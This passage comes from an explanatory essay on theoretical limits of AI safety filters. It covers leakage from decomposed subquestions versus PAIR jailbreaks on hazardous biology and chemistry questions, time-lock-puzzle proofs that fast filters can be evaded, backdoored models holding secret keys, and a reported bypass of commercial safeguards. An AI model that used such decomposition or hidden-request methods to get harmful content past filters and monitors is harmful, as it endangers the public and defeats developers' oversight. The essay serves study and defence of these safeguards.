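If an attacker's confidence in the answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

The researchers applied this measure to multiple-choice questions from WMDP that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. They used a small model to attack a larger one protected by the same filter. The small model either asked a series of harmless-looking subquestions or used PAIR, an automated jailbreak.

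| Attacking model and subject | Leakage, subquestions | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, subquestions | Flags per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

For comparison, going from a random guess among four options to certainty would give 1.39. The subquestions leaked more in every row, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance. They also triggered fewer flags. These attacks typically took six exchanges.

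The comparison somewhat favours the subquestions, because the jailbreak had to get the larger model to answer a forbidden question outright, while an attacker using subquestions could learn a little from every reply. Multiple-choice questions also make it easier to choose useful subquestions because they list the possible answers, which someone planning a real attack does not have.

Glukhov and colleagues then prove that a defence against leakage would make the model less useful to innocent users. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most k · ε, plus a term for any dependence between them. A developer can enforce this limit by returning the model's answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. Suppose the most revealing question leaks 0.5, and the developer wants to limit total leakage to 1 across 100 questions. Then ε is 0.01, and the system can return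 real answers only 2% of the time, so innocent users would get 2% of the normal value from any question.

A more general theorem limits how much innocent users can learn under any defence of this kind. The limit is tightest for people whose questions resemble the harmful ones, so a defence could block nearly everything a toxicologist wants to learn but would block little of what a novelist wants.

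The theorem doesn't give the value of ε for a real model. Calculating it would mean finding the most revealing question for every attacker the developer wants to stop, given what each attacker already knows. The total must also include questions from all of an attacker's accounts, so a limit on each account works only if people can't easily open more.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

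Developers want filters to be fast and cheap to run. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can let some attacks past a filter, however it is trained. A revised version appeared in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

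Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and others introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known version multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get n, picks a number r, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to square r, take the remainder, square the result, and so on, t times in a row. Someone who knows them can first replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes it much smaller.

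Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then n is 77, and the solver squares ten times to get 16. The creator divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 directly. With a 2,048-bit n, the creator needs a few thousand multiplications, while the solver could need a billion squarings.

Ball and colleagues consider a program that makes random choices as it writes innocent prompts. They show that a puzzle concealing a harmful request can replace the random numbers behind those choices. A fast filter that could distinguish the resulting prompts from innocent ones could also distinguish the puzzle from random numbers, and the proof rests on the cryptographic assumption that nothing that fast can do so. Cryptographers use the same kind of argument, called a security reduction, to defend ciphers, but here it protects the attacker's message.

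The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that some harmful prompts can trigger and that no input filter much faster than the model can protect. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model runs in time t and the filters in time t^ε, with ε below 1. If ε is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter gets a million. In this form, the theorem doesn't cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's computation, because t/10 exceeds t^ε once t is large enough. A stronger assumption about a particular puzzle might extend the theorem to such filters.

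### Objections to the filter theorem

A reader could object that the model in the proof is contrived, because it contains a special routine that looks for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the result. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that every model behaves this way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as applying to any filter-based system and any future technology.

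Ball and colleagues have a good reply when a regulator or customer has to filter a model without being able to inspect it. The filter must then work whatever is inside the model, so a single counterexample is enough. The reply is much weaker for a developer guarding its own model, because its filter only has to work for that model.

They also argue that flaws that look artificial in theory often turn up later in practice. Their example is a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed far-fetched until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The warning is fair but selective, since many theoretical attacks on ciphers never become practical. In small experiments, Ball and colleagues found that many known jailbreaks got past two lightweight filters, which supports the general concern but doesn't test the theorem.

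The main theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues object that someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and that anyone with a trustworthy system that capable wouldn't need the untrusted one. They direct this argument at Yoshua Bengio and others, who proposed using a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals, to check other AI systems. Bengio's group had already accepted that the checker must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. But a checker can be as capable as another system without being able to replace it. It might be good at recognising dangerous requests and poor at writing software, and a developer might reasonably pay for both.

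Activation probes are a less compute-intensive way around the theorem, which covers only filters that have no access to the model's internals. If the model solves a puzzle and starts to act on the hidden request, a probe can examine activations from after that point without solving the puzzle itself. Whether the probe would detect the request has to be tested.

An output classifier may also catch what the input filter missed, unless the hidden request tells the model to disguise its answer. In a second theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that some model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter, even one more powerful than the model, can distinguish from harmless ones. In the proof, the harmful content is hidden in a puzzle that takes too long for the filter to solve and can be solved only outside the system, where far more time is available.

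This is an odd threat for misuse, because the person who wanted the answer would also have to solve the puzzle, and a filter given the same amount of time could solve it too. The theorem applies better to harms that emerge slowly, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

The 2025 version also proves that any filter running in polynomial time can be defeated, even one stronger than the model, but only if the model holds a secret key and cooperates with the attacker. This result could matter to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. A developer has no reason to plant such a key in its own model, although someone who tampered with the training might. Another theorem shows that if a watermark hidden in text can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can also survive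 a filter that edits prompts in that way instead of rejecting them.

### From existence to discovery

A proof that something exists may not help anyone find it. In the board game Hex, a short argument shows that the first player can always win, but nobody knows how on large boards. Rice's theorem similarly shows that every filter makes mistakes about some programs, but not how long an attacker would need to find a useful mistake.

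Wolf and colleagues' proof is more practical because it describes how to build the prompt. They also show that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the ill-behaved component will work. However, access to that component is hard to get. Someone with an open-weight model can fine-tune a substitute, as the researchers did, but could then use the substitute directly instead of attacking the original. A customer of a closed model would have to build the substitute from a different model and hope that its prompts also worked on the closed one. The formula gives only the length of the prompt, so it doesn't account for this work.

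The leakage theorem comes closest to estimating how long an attack would take. If an attacker needs a total leakage of 1 and each answer leaks at most 0.01, the attacker needs at least 100 questions on average, provided the answers are independent in the way the theorem requires. At 20 questions a day per account, that would take at least five days on average with one account, or one day with five. A developer could use this figure to decide how many questions to allow before checking someone's identity. But its accuracy would depend on the estimate of worst-case leakage, which nobody has measured for a deployed model.

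Account monitoring helps least when each request looks innocent. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, the Llama attacker's biology subquestions triggered a flag in only about one attack in 30. A monitor that only counted flags would miss nearly all of these attacks, so it would have to recognise the larger question that the subquestions form together. Ball and colleagues' construction is even harder to monitor because it needs only one prompt, but it works only if the model carries out the hidden computation.

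Their theorem appeared in July 2025. By October, Jaiden Fairoze and others had used the idea to get past the safeguards of several commercial models, with a much simpler method that involved no real cryptography. The attack might have come almost as soon without the proof, because other researchers had already used enciphered text to jailbreak language models in 2024.
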